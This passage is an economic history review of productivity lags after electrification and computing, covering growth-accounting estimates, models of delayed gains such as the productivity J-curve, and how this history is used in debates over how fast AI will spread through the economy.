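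Ristuccia and Solomou (2002), in *Electricity diffusion and Trend Acceleration in Inter-War Manufacturing Productivity*, tested the idea on four countries, using labor productivity data from censuses and similar sources. The table gives some of their manufacturing growth rates, in percent a year.

| Country | Earlier period | Growth | Later period | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1889–1906 | 1.3 | 1906–29 | 2.2 |
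| Britain | 1870–1913 | 1.3 | 1929–37 | 2.5 |
| Japan | 1896–1927 | 0.9 | 1927–38 | 3.1 |
| Germany | 1885–1913 | 2.1 | 1925–38 | 2.8 |

They concluded that the trend had accelerated everywhere except Germany, and that the acceleration was associated with the spread of electric power. German growth between the wars was fast, but no faster than in 1885–95 or 1902–13, and it followed a fall in productivity between 1913 and 1925, so much of it was recovery. Whether Germany was an exception is a close call, because Britain and Japan were also recovering from poor wartime and postwar years. The results place Japan's acceleration after 1927, whereas Minami placed it in the early 1920s.

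For the United States, Ristuccia and Solomou separated the long-run trend from the business cycle with a Kalman filter, which lets trend growth drift from year to year. They estimated that trend growth rose between 1906 and 1924 and then levelled off, and that part of the 1920s boom was cyclical. This makes the change look more gradual than sudden. However, a method that assumes gradual drift tends to spread a sudden change over the surrounding years, so the early start is weaker evidence of a gradual change than it seems. Their 2014 article was more sceptical of the whole idea.

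### How much of the surge came from electricity

In 1990 David attributed about half of the acceleration in American manufacturing productivity, in a statistical sense, to the growth of secondary motors, which mostly drove machinery on the shop floor. Productivity had accelerated more in industries that had added more of these motors. But industries that invested heavily in motors may also have been improving in other ways, in which case this estimate would be too high.

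Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2015), in *A Vision of the Growth Process in a Technologically Progressive Economy*, found a smaller figure. They rebuilt Kendrick's estimates with more industries and a fuller allowance for workers' education. Better-educated workers count as a larger input, which leaves less growth unexplained. They put total factor productivity growth in the private economy at 1.3 percent a year in 1899–1941, against Kendrick's 1.7. They then split manufacturing capital into electrical and other equipment, and reran David's statistical analysis on the new data to estimate the benefits of electrical equipment beyond its owners' direct return. They estimated that electricity accounted for 28 percent of productivity growth in manufacturing during the 1920s.

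The part of growth due to electricity also varied more between industries than the rest did. Bakker and colleagues therefore thought that the growth of the 1920s only looked like yeast, and that many separate improvements had happened to arrive in many industries at once. The industries that led in one period seldom led in the next. Over the whole period, large sectors such as wholesale and retail trade contributed much more to growth than new ones such as electrical machinery.

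In both estimates, other causes account for half or more of the surge. But 28 percent of a growth rate of around 5 percent is about 1.4 percentage points a year, a large contribution for one technology. David and Wright would also count some of the other causes, such as assembly lines, as part of electrification's effect, because wires suited a moving line better than shafts did. Economists probably disagree partly because they draw that boundary in different places.

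In *The Most Technologically Progressive Decade of the Century* (2003), Alexander Field calculated that total factor productivity in the private economy outside farming grew faster in 1929–41 than in any other comparable period of the twentieth century. Manufacturing had dominated growth in the 1920s, but in the 1930s the gains spread across much more of the economy. Bakker and colleagues dispute this ranking, estimating that total factor productivity grew 1.87 percent a year in 1929–41, compared with 2.00 percent in 1948–60 and 2.23 percent in 1960–73.

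In both accounts, productivity growth slowed in manufacturing after 1929 but stayed rapid in the economy as a whole for decades. This matters more than the ranking for judging whether the change was sudden or gradual. The surge of the 1920s is clear in that decade's manufacturing figures but barely visible in economy-wide averages over roughly forty years. Abramovitz and David estimate that total factor productivity grew at close to 1.4 percent a year in both 1890–1929 and 1929–66.

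### The computer surge of 1995–2004

American productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, output per hour in private business grew by 1.5 percent a year in 1990–95 and 2.5 percent in 1995–98. Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, economists at the Federal Reserve, had argued for years that computers were too small a part of the capital stock to matter much. But in *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s* (2000), they attributed about two-thirds of the one-point acceleration to information technology, with firms' use of it adding nearly half a point and faster progress in making computers and chips adding roughly a quarter of a point.

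In *Does the "New Economy" Measure Up to the Great Inventions of the Past?* (2000), Robert Gordon of Northwestern University argued that output per hour usually rises in a boom because firms work their existing staff and equipment harder. He estimated that this effect accounted for 0.5 percentage points of a 1.3-point acceleration in the growth of output per hour. Outside durable goods manufacturing, which includes computers, the acceleration was smaller, and the effect accounted for about three-quarters of it. He also doubted that computers and the internet could change how people lived as much as electricity, the internal combustion engine or indoor plumbing had.

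Later events partly contradicted him. If the boom had been the main cause, productivity growth should have faded with the recession of 2001, but it stayed high for about three years afterwards. Computers may also have caused some of the growth he counted as cyclical, since better scheduling let firms keep smaller stocks and leave fewer workers idle. His view that the effect would be short-lived has held up better.

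John Fernald's *Productivity and Potential Output Before, During, and After the Great Recession* (2014) dated the end of the surge to about 2004. The slowdown therefore began several years before the financial crisis that many people had blamed for it. Fernald located it in industries that made information technology or used it intensively, which fits a return to normal growth after a run of exceptional gains. David Byrne, Oliner and Sichel estimated in 2013 that output per hour in the non-farm business sector grew by about 1.6 percent a year in 1974–95, 3.1 percent in 1995–2004 and 1.6 percent in 2004–12.

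### Whether David's forecast came true

David's narrow claim was that disappointment in 1990 was premature, and the productivity surge that began five years later supports it. Taken literally, though, his comparison of 1990 with 1900 implies that the computer's counterpart to the surge of 1919–29 should have run from about 2009 to 2019. Productivity growth was slow in those years, and the actual surge had ended about five years before 2009. It started some 25 years after the microprocessor, whereas the electrical surge came almost forty years after Pearl Street.

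The gains also came from different sources. Bakker and colleagues cite a breakdown by Byrne and his co-authors, in which growing use of information technology added 0.78 percentage points a year to growth in output per hour in 1995–2004, and productivity gains in the small industry that made the equipment added 0.72. Together they made up about half of that growth. Firms' returns to computers do rise over several years, as one would expect from David's argument, but nearly half of the direct contribution came from cheaper and better machines. In the 1920s the gains came overwhelmingly from the factories that used electricity.

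The productivity surge from electrification looks far larger than the one from computing, at four or five extra percentage points of growth a year compared with one and a half. But the electrical surge took place in manufacturing, which produced roughly a quarter of national output. Spread over the whole economy, the extra growth of the 1920s comes to little more than one point a year, about the same as the acceleration after 1995. The comparison is rough because it sets total factor productivity against output per hour, but it suggests that the two surges differed less in the national statistics than the manufacturing figures imply.

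### Objections to the analogy

Triplett thought the analogy between the dynamo and the computer was unsound. He argued that the price of computing power had fallen so much faster than the price of electricity ever did that one technology's timetable was a poor guide to the other's.

David replied in 2000 that the relevant price was that of computer services, meaning hardware and software together. Sichel had estimated that this price fell by 7.9 percent a year in 1987–93. By comparison, the real price of electric power fell by 1.3 percent a year in 1892–1902, 6.8 percent a year over the following decade and 10 percent a year in 1912–20. Triplett answered that such estimates left out improvements in the software that came with each machine. David countered that bulkier programs used up much of the extra processing speed, so users gained less than the specifications suggested.

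David was right that the price figures did not rule out the comparison, which was all he claimed. But he had matched 1987–93 with the 1890s, and at those stages the price of computer services was falling about six times as fast as the price of electricity. Some of the drop in electricity prices after 1912 must also reflect wartime inflation, because general prices roughly doubled while regulated rates lagged behind. Triplett's objection suggests that the lag should have been shorter for computers, as it was.

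Other critics had said that computers were spreading much faster than motors had. Motors took about 25 years to go from 0.5 to 38 percent of factory drive, while computers took about 18 years to cover the same range as a share of equipment services. David thought secondary motors were a better comparison because they did more for productivity. Their share of factory drive grew by 26.2 percent a year in 1899–1914, against 26.4 percent for the computer share in 1979–97. This close match depends partly on extrapolation, because the computer data ended in 1992 and David extended the trend of the last two years to 1997. The comparison is also uneven because the computer figures rise with machine quality, whereas the motor figures only add up horsepower.

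David never presented the analogy as a forecast of when productivity would rise. In *Computer and Dynamo*, the longer 1989 version of his argument, he warned that the comparison would have many limitations if readers took it literally. David and Wright developed the point more fully, arguing that similar numbers in two episodes are more likely to be a coincidence than a sign of the same mechanism. History can justify saying that it is too early to be disappointed, but not that a surge must come, or when. Diffusion depends on the decisions and expectations of firms and governments, which are not fixed in advance.

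A forecast of a surge at an unstated date is very hard to refute. If growth had stayed low until 2005, defenders of the analogy could have pointed out that electricity took longer. The surge of 1995–2004 was consistent with David's view, but a surge at any other time within a wide range would have been too.

### An event inside a process

American productivity growth surged in the 1920s, when electricity came into majority use after a lag of almost forty years. The change was abrupt enough that an economist can date it to within a few years using annual figures.

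Growth rates make the end of a long transition look more dramatic than it is. Suppose that reorganizing around a new technology raises a factory's productivity by half, once. If all factories reorganize over ten years, productivity grows an extra 4 percent a year during that decade, and then growth returns to its old rate. Productivity stays higher than it would have been, but a chart of growth rates shows a spike. A surge followed by a slowdown is therefore the expected pattern when a long transition finishes, and Fernald interpreted the years after 2004 this way. The Depression makes it harder to say whether American manufacturing followed the same pattern after 1929.

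Factories can also electrify without much of a spike in productivity growth. When factories electrified in Britain, productivity growth accelerated modestly. In Germany it was mostly no faster than it had been in earlier periods, and the evidence for Japan depends on which estimates one uses. In the United States, the last phase of conversion coincided with expensive labor, cheap utility power, easy credit and a supply of high school graduates. An American statistician in 1910 could have used census figures to follow the spread of motors, but not to predict that a war and two immigration laws would help compress the productivity gains into a single decade.

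## Economic models of delayed effects

The American surge of the 1920s depended on events that no theory of technology could have forecast. An economic model can still show which assumptions make an invention produce a slow start and a later surge, and what else we should find in the records if those assumptions are right. Older growth models could not represent a delay, and economists began building models that could in the 1990s.

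### Sowing and reaping

*A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap* (Helpman and Trajtenberg, 1994) sets out the best-known early model, in which a new general-purpose technology is useless on its own. Firms first have to develop components that work with it, as engineers did with motors, controls and machine tools for electric power. This takes workers away from making goods, so output falls or grows slowly while producers continue to use the old technology. Growth speeds up only after producers switch, which they do once the new technology has enough components to outperform the old one.

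A simplified example shows how output can stall and then surge even though development work proceeds at a steady pace. Suppose that:

output = quality of the technology × (number of components ÷ 100) × workers making goods

The old technology has a quality of 1 and 100 components, so 100 workers produce 100 units. The new one has a quality of 1.25 but no components yet. If ten workers leave production and together develop ten components a year, output drops to 90 and stays there for eight years. By then the new technology has 80 components and matches the old one (1.25 × 0.8 × 90 = 90), so producers switch. Output is 101 a year later and 112.5 the year after that. If the ten workers then return to making goods, output reaches 125, a rise of 39 percent in little more than two years.

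The model makes strong assumptions. Components for the old technology do not fit the new one, and workers can move freely between making goods and developing components. New technologies arrive from outside the economy at regular intervals, and everyone foresees their arrival. Nobody in 1870 could have predicted the dynamo's arrival this way, but the two phases would probably still occur if a technology arrived unexpectedly, since the work of developing components begins only after it arrives. Foresight matters more for investors in components, who earn nothing until producers switch to the new technology and so must believe that other firms will develop enough of the remaining components.

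Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992), in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, argued that the makers and users of a general-purpose technology will innovate "too little, too late" if they deal with each other only through ordinary market transactions. A motor maker who improves his product raises the value of machine tools designed around it, but the toolmaker keeps part of that gain, and the same is true in reverse. Each side also has trouble forecasting what the other will invent.

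A more serious difficulty is the size of the dip, because output cannot fall by more than the share of resources that moves into development. The United States has spent roughly 2 to 3.5 percent of its national output on research and development since the late 1950s, and much less before the Second World War. If a new technology drew an extra 2 percent of output into development over ten years, growth would be 0.2 percentage points a year lower. David reported a slowdown of 1.4 points after 1966. To explain a slowdown of that size, the model would have to count as development much that firms do not call research, such as redesigning factories and retraining staff.

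The timing of the dip also varies between models. In Helpman and Trajtenberg's model, it comes as soon as the technology arrives. In Aghion and Howitt's *On the Macroeconomic Effects of Major Technological Change* (1998), firms in each sector look for a successful example to copy before they experiment. There are hardly any examples at first, so few workers leave production to experiment. Experiments later multiply, and productivity slows during the steep part of the S-shaped adoption curve. American electrification fits this timing better, since manufacturing productivity barely grew in 1909–19, when the electric share of factory drive was rising fastest. This is weak evidence, though, because the period includes the war years.

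In a second paper, *Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* (1996), Helpman and Trajtenberg model sectors that adopt a new technology one after another. Each adoption brings a small dip and recovery. After the last sector adopts, all of them start developing components again, and this second wave brings a period of sustained growth. The broad acceleration across American industries in the 1920s looks something like the second wave. But Jovanovic and Rousseau found that manufacturing sectors had taken up electricity at about the same time as one another, so there is little sign of the sector-by-sector adoption that comes before the second wave in the model.

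### What owners knew about the old technology

Atkeson and Kehoe (2006), in *Modeling the Transition to a New Economy*, explain the delay by the learning that is lost when a plant closes, without assuming any missing components. In their model, a plant opens with the best design available that year and then improves through learning. Each year the owner compares the plant's prospects with those of a new plant that has a better design but has to learn from the beginning. In their example, two plants open in 1860. The unlucky one closes in 1863, and its manager starts again with the 1864 design. The lucky one keeps using its 1860 design until it closes in 1890.

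When better designs start to arrive faster, plants close in order of how much they have learned, starting with those that have learned least. This produces an S-shaped adoption curve. Productivity growth rises slowly because much of the workforce stays for decades in old plants that are still worth running.

In Atkeson and Kehoe's model, the delay depends on how much plants learn. Earlier researchers measured learning by output per worker and found very little. In one study, output per worker rose by only 15 percent over a plant's first fifteen years. Atkeson and Kehoe think this is the wrong measure, because a plant that becomes more efficient hires more workers and installs more machines until its output per worker is back near the average. Learning therefore appears as growth in size. Surviving plants in the same study grew by about 500 percent in those fifteen years. In census data for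 1988, twenty-year-old American manufacturing plants together employed more than seven times as many people as brand-new ones. But plants also grow because they find customers or get cheaper loans, so size probably overstates learning somewhat.

Atkeson and Kehoe then simulated electrification with different amounts of learning. The simulated economy starts in 1869 with output per hour growing by 1.6 percent a year, the actual trend in American manufacturing in 1869–99. That year, plant designs unexpectedly and permanently begin to improve faster, at a pace that eventually raises growth to 3.3 percent. Because the change in technology is abrupt, any delay in growth comes from the plants.

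| Learning in the model | Years until productivity growth is one point higher | Years until new plants make half of output |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred from plant size | 50 | 46 |
| Based on output per worker | 8 | 6 |
| None on average | 5 | 4 |

The first version matches the record well, although Atkeson and Kehoe did not choose its learning parameters to fit this period. Electric motors took 50 years from 1869 to reach half of factory power. They took about 20 years to go from 5 to 50 percent, compared with 19 years in the model. The model also reproduces the rise in steam's share of factory power from about 50 to 80 percent between 1869 and 1899, because existing steam plants keep learning and expanding. Atkeson and Kehoe point out that models based on missing complementary inputs do not explain why investment in the old technology continued.

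The match is weaker than it first appears. The model starts in 1869, about fourteen years before anyone is likely to have driven factory machinery by electricity. To compare the model with the census, Atkeson and Kehoe treat every electric motor as belonging to a plant built since 1869, and every steam engine as belonging to an older one. But the Ponemah mill put motors in an old building, and many owners chose steam for new plants into the 1900s. The simulated growth rate also climbs smoothly, to 2.3 percent a year in 1899–1929, compared with 2.6 percent in the data. These thirty-year averages hide the surge of the 1920s, so the model explains a slow acceleration but not the jump.

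It also assumes that technical change sped up in the late nineteenth century. Atkeson and Kehoe take this view from historians and acknowledge that someone could reject it. If the pace of improvement rose only several decades later, there was no long lag to explain, though the pattern of adoption would still need an explanation.

The model's most useful result for other transitions is that new technologies replace old ones faster when the old economy was growing faster. Suppose learning has made an old plant 50 percent more efficient than when it opened. If designs improve by 1 percent a year, it takes about forty years before a newly built plant can match the old one from the start. At 4 percent a year, it takes only ten. Owners in a fast-changing economy therefore abandon old plants sooner and never build up as much knowledge. In the simulation, when the old economy grows by 1.5 percent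 a year, the share of output made with old technologies rises from 42 to 78 percent in the first thirty years of the transition. When the old economy grows by 3.5 percent a year, that share falls from 97 to 1 percent.

American manufacturing was already growing quickly when computers spread, so by this reasoning the transition should have been fast. To make it as slow as electrification, Atkeson and Kehoe had to assume that more than half of the workforce was in organizations whose business practices were over sixty years old. Life insurers, which had used punched cards for decades, might come close to this, but it seems implausible for most American employers.

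### The productivity J-curve

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson argue in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021) that part of the delay exists only in the statistics. National accounts and firms' own accounts mostly do not count spending on training and reorganization as investment, although it creates lasting value. Early on, the statistics therefore leave out part of what the economy produces. Later, they include the extra output but not the earlier investment that helped to create it.

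The size of the error follows from growth accounting. Total output equals recorded output plus unrecorded investment. It grows with total factor productivity, labor, ordinary capital and the unrecorded capital that past reorganization has built up. Subtracting unrecorded investment from total output gives the figure that statisticians see. Subtracting the contributions of labor and ordinary capital from its growth then gives approximately:

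recorded productivity growth = true productivity growth + (unrecorded capital's income as a share of output × growth of that capital) − (unrecorded investment as a share of output × growth of that investment)

At first, firms have little unrecorded capital but are quickly increasing their investment in it. Suppose this investment is 2 percent of output, the capital earns 0.5 percent of output, and the investment and the capital both grow by 30 percent a year. Recorded growth is then too low by 0.6 − 0.15, or 0.45 percentage points. Years later the investment has levelled off, while the capital earns 4 percent of output and still grows by 5 percent a year. Recorded growth is now too high by 0.2 percentage points. A graph of the error over time dips and then climbs above its starting point, roughly like a J.

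Suppose an economy produces 100, all of it recorded, and then shifts 5 of that into reorganization that nobody records. Official output falls to 95, although true output is still 100. Once the reorganization is complete, the spending on it stops and the economy produces 108, all of it recorded. Official output then grows by 13.7 percent (108 ÷ 95), while true output grows by 8 percent. Over the whole episode, both measures grow by 8 percent, so only the timing of growth is wrong in the official statistics.

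Productivity is harder to correct than output. If labor and ordinary capital did not change, statisticians would credit the whole 13.7 percent to total factor productivity. But some or all of the true 8 percent was a return on the reorganization.

Helpman and Trajtenberg's dip is partly of this kind. In the example with components, the output of goods fell from 100 to 90 because ten workers stopped making goods. If their components were worth as much as the goods they would have made, total output did not fall.

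Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that counting unrecorded investment related to computer hardware and software would raise the level of US total factor productivity at the end of 2017 by 15.9 percent. Spread evenly over the 46 years since the microprocessor, this would add about 0.3 points a year to growth, a substantial correction but less than a quarter of the slowdown David reported. In a completed J-curve, the later overstatement would have offset much of the earlier understatement, so a gap this large suggests that the investment was still under way in 2017.

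Economists cannot observe unrecorded investment directly, so they usually infer it from the stock market. They reason that if investors value a firm at far more than its recorded assets, they must be paying for something the accounts omit. Suppose a firm's buildings and equipment would cost $100 million to replace, and its shares and debt are worth $150 million. The extra $50 million could reflect trained staff and good procedures, but it could also reflect monopoly power or excessive optimism among investors, as with many technology companies before the 2000 crash. The direction of the correction for unrecorded investment therefore seems more reliable than its size.

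### Does economic history need the concept?

Most of these models start from a single general-purpose technology, or a sequence of them. Alexander Field doubts that economic historians need the concept. As Nuvolari recounts, Field objected that the criteria for a general-purpose technology are much less clear than they look, and that writers had kept finding new examples. The lists now include the water wheel, the factory system, mass production and chemical engineering. If so many things qualify, the label does little to help identify the technologies behind long-run growth. David and Wright used the concept themselves but also worried that the lists were growing too long.

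Bekar and colleagues replied that many critics were attacking the early models rather than the concept itself. Those models made a slowdown and a surge inevitable, so critics treated the absence of either as evidence against the concept. In later models, a new general-purpose technology can sustain growth without causing a slowdown or a surge. Bekar and colleagues also accept that some marginal cases will remain uncertain.

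The failure of one model does not discredit the concept of a general-purpose technology. But if such a technology need not cause a slowdown or a surge, calling electricity a general-purpose technology does not explain why American productivity surged in the 1920s. Historians still have to examine wages, utility rates, factory layouts and whatever else changed then. Field would presumably say that they could do this without the label.

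### Many linked innovations

Nuvolari himself objects that the models use too small a unit of analysis. He prefers the Swedish economist Erik Dahmén's "development block", a set of complementary activities in which progress in one stimulates progress in the others. For the British Industrial Revolution, he suggests a block of machinery, machine tools, steam engines, coal and iron making. For computing, the block would be semiconductors, computers, software and networking equipment.

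Complementary changes need not happen together. British textile machinery came before steam power, and organization sometimes changed before the machines did. In several branches of the textile trade, owners gathered workers into factories to use the same spinning jennies and handlooms they had used at home, partly to supervise them more closely. Faster machines later made factories much harder to compete with. In Helpman and Trajtenberg's model, by contrast, the technology always arrives first and the complementary inputs follow.

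Even within British industry, steam power stayed concentrated. By Nuvolari's figures, mining, textiles and metal manufacture had 88 percent of industrial steam power in 1870 and still had 71 percent in 1907. Steam equipment made up about 3 percent of the capital stock in mining and manufacturing in 1800, 10 percent in 1870 and 12 percent in 1907. An account of British growth based only on the steam engine would leave out most of the economy for most of the period.

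The concept of development blocks is also a response to the theory of long waves. In *Business Cycles* (1939), Schumpeter argued that basic innovations arrive in clusters and produce waves of growth lasting about fifty years. Economists largely ignored this idea during the steady growth after the Second World War, but Christopher Freeman and others revived it in the 1980s, arguing that whole technological systems drive the waves. Nuvolari thinks the dates do not fit, since some of these systems, like steam power, lasted far longer than one wave. He favours the older division into first, second and third industrial revolutions, with a looser connection between technology and growth.

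Carlota Perez, one of Freeman's collaborators, revised the theory differently. She describes five "great surges of development" since the late eighteenth century. Each begins with an installation period, in which investors put large sums into new industries, often until a financial crash. In the deployment period that follows, the rest of the economy reorganizes around those industries. Perez does not claim that either period will show up in total output figures.

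Perez's dates differ from those of the other accounts. She dates the microprocessor surge from 1971 and treats the 1920s as the installation period of a surge based on oil, cars and mass production, which began with Ford's Model T in 1908. She places electricity mainly in an earlier surge that started in the 1870s. By these dates, the productivity gains of the 1920s came after the main deployment of electricity but before the deployment of mass production.

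The financial part of Perez's scheme fits the crashes of 1929 and 2000 well. The scheme's weakness is that she sets the length of each period after the fact, so a late or weak deployment can always be explained by institutions failing to adapt. Nuvolari makes a similar criticism of Freeman's work, and says that nobody has systematically measured the links between the innovations in each system or their effect on growth. Nobody has yet done so for his development blocks either.

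### Data that could separate the accounts

These explanations all allow a long delay, so its length cannot distinguish between them. They differ in what they predict would happen during the delay.

| Account | What the records should show |
|---|---|
| Missing components | Engineers and inventors move to the new technology years before productivity rises, and work on improving the old one dries up |
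| Built-up knowledge | The old plants that have grown most are the last to close, and industries that were already changing quickly switch sooner |
| Unrecorded investment | Spending on training and reorganization rises well before the surge, and corrected figures show a smaller slowdown and a smaller surge |
| Development block | Growth accelerates only where all the linked innovations are available, whichever of them arrived last |
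| Perez's surges | A financial boom and crash separate the early investment from widespread use |

Some evidence already bears on these predictions. Electrical patents grew rapidly as a share of all patents in the 1870s and 1880s, as the missing-components account requires. But non-electric capacity in American factories grew by about half between 1899 and 1909, which better fits the built-up-knowledge account. Neither account easily explains the finding by Fiszbein and colleagues that power-intensive industries near hydroelectric plants gained early. Components should have been about as scarce near those plants as elsewhere, and manufacturers about as attached to steam, so the price of power must have mattered separately.

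Comparisons between countries would be the best test of development blocks. Britain still lacked a national grid in the 1920s, but it differed from the United States in too many other ways for a comparison of the two to be enough. A test would need many more countries, with records of when each got utilities, machine tools and trained engineers. Testing the J-curve would require firms' records of what they spent on training and reorganization. Surveys could collect this information now, but few firms recorded it in the 1980s, and fewer still in the 1910s.

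Built-up knowledge may be the easiest explanation to test. Matching Damron's reports on North Carolina cotton mills with the mills' founding dates could show whether the older mills that had grown most were the last to give up steam and water power.

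## Uses of the historical record in forecasts about AI

People who forecast the effects of AI often cite electricity and computing. Some expect AI to change economies over decades, as those technologies did. Others think that whatever delayed the earlier gains will delay AI much less. Choosing between these views depends largely on what caused the earlier delays, which economists have not settled.

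### The case for a transition lasting decades

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known case for slow change in their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they mean that AI resembles earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity, not that it is unimportant. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor 2025) restates their argument that AI brings benefits and harms when people deploy it, not when developers build it, and that many steps separate the two. They therefore expect slow effects even if AI systems keep improving rapidly, and they think neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change that expectation.

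The essay *AI as Normal Technology* uses the sequence of invention, innovation and diffusion, but splits diffusion into early adoption by individuals and adaptation by organizations and legal systems. Narayanan's slides of the same title list what limits the speed of each stage.

| Stage | Example | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Language models | Researchers crowd into the same methods |
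| Innovation | A code editor with AI built in | A model that can do a task may not do it reliably |
| Early adoption | Individuals make simple apps with AI | People need time to learn, and some uses are unsafe |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalization | Organizations, laws and norms have to change |

A language model can pass the bar exam, but a product for lawyers needs abilities that the exam does not test. Narayanan also thinks that developers have used up most of what models can learn from the internet, and that further progress requires learning from use. Slow adoption would then slow innovation too. He gives the example of self-driving cars, which took decades to develop. Adaptation is the hardest stage to forecast because it often requires collective decisions. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of not modernizing it are obvious.

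The historical precedent for this last stage is factory electrification, which paid off fully only after owners reorganized their plants. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in the original essay that "diffusion is limited by the speed of human, organizational, and institutional change" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger 2025). Several economists use the same history. In *How Should We Think About the Economics of AI?*, a conversation with Krugman, Brynjolfsson put the lag between the first factory motors and the big productivity gains at about 30 to 40 years. DeLong, in *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology* (his abbreviation for modern machine-learning models), expects people to find new uses of AI worth paying for, but only after "quite a while" by the standards of financial markets. Mary Daly, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, also drew on the history of earlier technologies in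 a February 2026 speech.

Electricity is a weaker precedent for slow gains from AI than these writers suggest. Fiszbein and colleagues blame much of the national delay on a lack of cheap power, whereas anyone with an internet connection already has cheap access to AI. If they are right, electricity is a reason to expect faster gains from AI. It supports a slow forecast only to the extent that reorganization caused the delay. Computing is better evidence for a slow forecast. Large firms could buy computers freely in the 1980s and 1990s, yet measured returns kept rising for five to seven years, and life insurers took up to twenty-five years to change their procedures.

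### Light bulb, dynamo or microscope

AI can be compared with inventions other than electricity. In *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (2026), Baily, Byrne and colleagues ask what kind of invention generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code) is. In an earlier version of the article, they framed this as a choice between the light bulb, the dynamo and the microscope.

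The light bulb stands for an invention whose effect on growth ends once everyone has it. The dynamo stands for a general-purpose technology, which can set off repeated waves of adoption. The microscope stands for an invention that makes research more productive, so its effect on growth can last as long as researchers keep making discoveries with it.

Baily and colleagues conclude that generative AI has features of both the dynamo and the microscope, and they call the evidence suggestive. The evidence that it resembles the dynamo is fairly good, since programmers, hospitals and banks are already building their own tools on top of language models. The evidence that it resembles the microscope is thinner. An index of American AI patents rose by 50 percent in 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT, and has stayed near that level since. The index also counts inventions in AI rather than inventions made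 using AI. About 60 listed companies a quarter have mentioned AI in connection with research since 2023, a small share of all listed companies.

Two reasons for caution come from the history of computing. Firms built around digital technology from their founding have adopted AI most readily because they had less to reorganize. New factories designed for electric power had the same advantage. The gains may also take a long time to arrive. Engineers had the transistor and the basic design of computers by the end of the 1940s, but the productivity surge came about fifty years later, which was about twenty-five years after the microprocessor.

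Another caution is that the baseline, recent productivity growth, already includes the effects of earlier software and machine learning, which may be fading. Generative AI would have to replace those gains before it could raise growth above its recent rate. If it only replaced them, national statistics would show no change in growth, even though the technology had mattered a great deal.

### Why the old lag might not apply

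In April 2026, RAND, an American research organization, published *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review of forecasts about artificial general intelligence, which it defines as systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Language models drafted most of the text, and the researchers directed and checked it. The review treats the speed of diffusion as one of three main disagreements in the field, separate from how soon such systems will exist and how fast they will then improve.

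One argument for a shorter lag is that AI could help to install itself, which electric motors could not do. A capable enough AI system might work out how to fit into a firm, solve its own technical problems and learn on the job. The history of office computing gives this argument some support. Much of the delay in leaving mainframes came from finding out what old programs did and rewriting them, and language models can already do part of that work. But managers would still have to decide such things as which of a bank's old exceptions to keep and who should approve a loan, and they might take as long as before.

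Existing networks are another reason to expect a shorter lag. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within about two months of its release in 2022 because its users already had computers, phones and internet connections. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that this measures deployment, or access to a product, rather than diffusion. A year later ChatGPT had apparently only doubled, to 200 million users. Almost a year after OpenAI added models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of users used them on a given day. Surveys found that most American doctors used AI, but that included transcribing dictated notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11 percent in 2023 to 12 percent in 2024.

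These figures are from 2025 or earlier and may be out of date, but the distinction is still sound. It matches the difference Comin and Mestieri found across countries between a technology's arrival and its intensity of use. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that instant access has removed one step and "probably made diffusion slightly faster." If access was the main cause of delay in electrification, "slightly" understates the effect.

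The third argument is that AI could speed up research, including research on AI. In Tom Davidson's 2023 model, described in the RAND review, AI systems take over part of the work of improving AI. Even partial automation then leads to faster progress, which allows more automation. Steam engines and motors did little to speed up their own improvement, so we can learn little about this effect from earlier lags. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the limits on AI's effects are mostly external, such as regulation and organizations, so an AI that improved its own design would still run into them. But they acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI does come to improve itself.

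### Objections to the inference from gradual effects

Some critics accept that AI's first effects will be gradual but reject what Narayanan and Kapoor conclude from that. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the Substack writer oliviahelens objects that they move from "impacts arrive gradually" to continuity with past technologies, and then to the claim that AI is normal. Gradual impacts do not imply that AI is normal. Any S-shaped curve starts slowly, so a slow start is weak evidence either way.

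*Is AI as Normal Technology a Misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions whether AI would be "normal" in a future Narayanan described in an interview, where chief executives could hand most of their big decisions to AI systems. A system able to run a company could presumably also plan the company's reorganization, which might shorten the lag.

Writers on online forums have long argued about whether AI's abilities will improve gradually or in a jump. Paul Christiano argued in 2018 that before AI speeds up research dramatically, a weaker version will speed it up modestly, and people will notice. Eliezer Yudkowsky thought a single project could pull far ahead of the rest of the world. AI Impacts collected examples of historical jumps in technology partly to provide a baseline for this debate. Large jumps were a minority of its cases, which favours Christiano, but they concern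 technical performance and so give little guidance on economic effects.

"Gradual" also means something different in this debate. As Sarma and colleagues explain, Christiano called the change slow if the world economy doubles over four years before it ever doubles in one. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year, whereas American manufacturing productivity grew by about 5 percent a year in the 1920s, the fastest surge in this history. Someone could therefore agree with Christiano that AI will arrive gradually and still expect it to bring faster change than any earlier general-purpose technology.

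### Four technologies on one timeline

In *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (November 2026), Esposito and Zhang try to measure whether AI is moving faster than electricity, the personal computer and the internet did. They use up to three dates for each technology: a breakthrough, a first usable product and a mass standard. For electricity, the breakthrough is the electric lamp and the Pearl Street power station in 1879–82, and the first usable product is the transmission line from Niagara Falls in 1896. For the personal computer, the dates are the microprocessor in 1971, the first mass-market machines in 1977 and the IBM PC in 1981. For AI, they are the image-recognition program AlexNet in 2012, OpenAI's language model GPT-2 in 2019 and ChatGPT in 2022.

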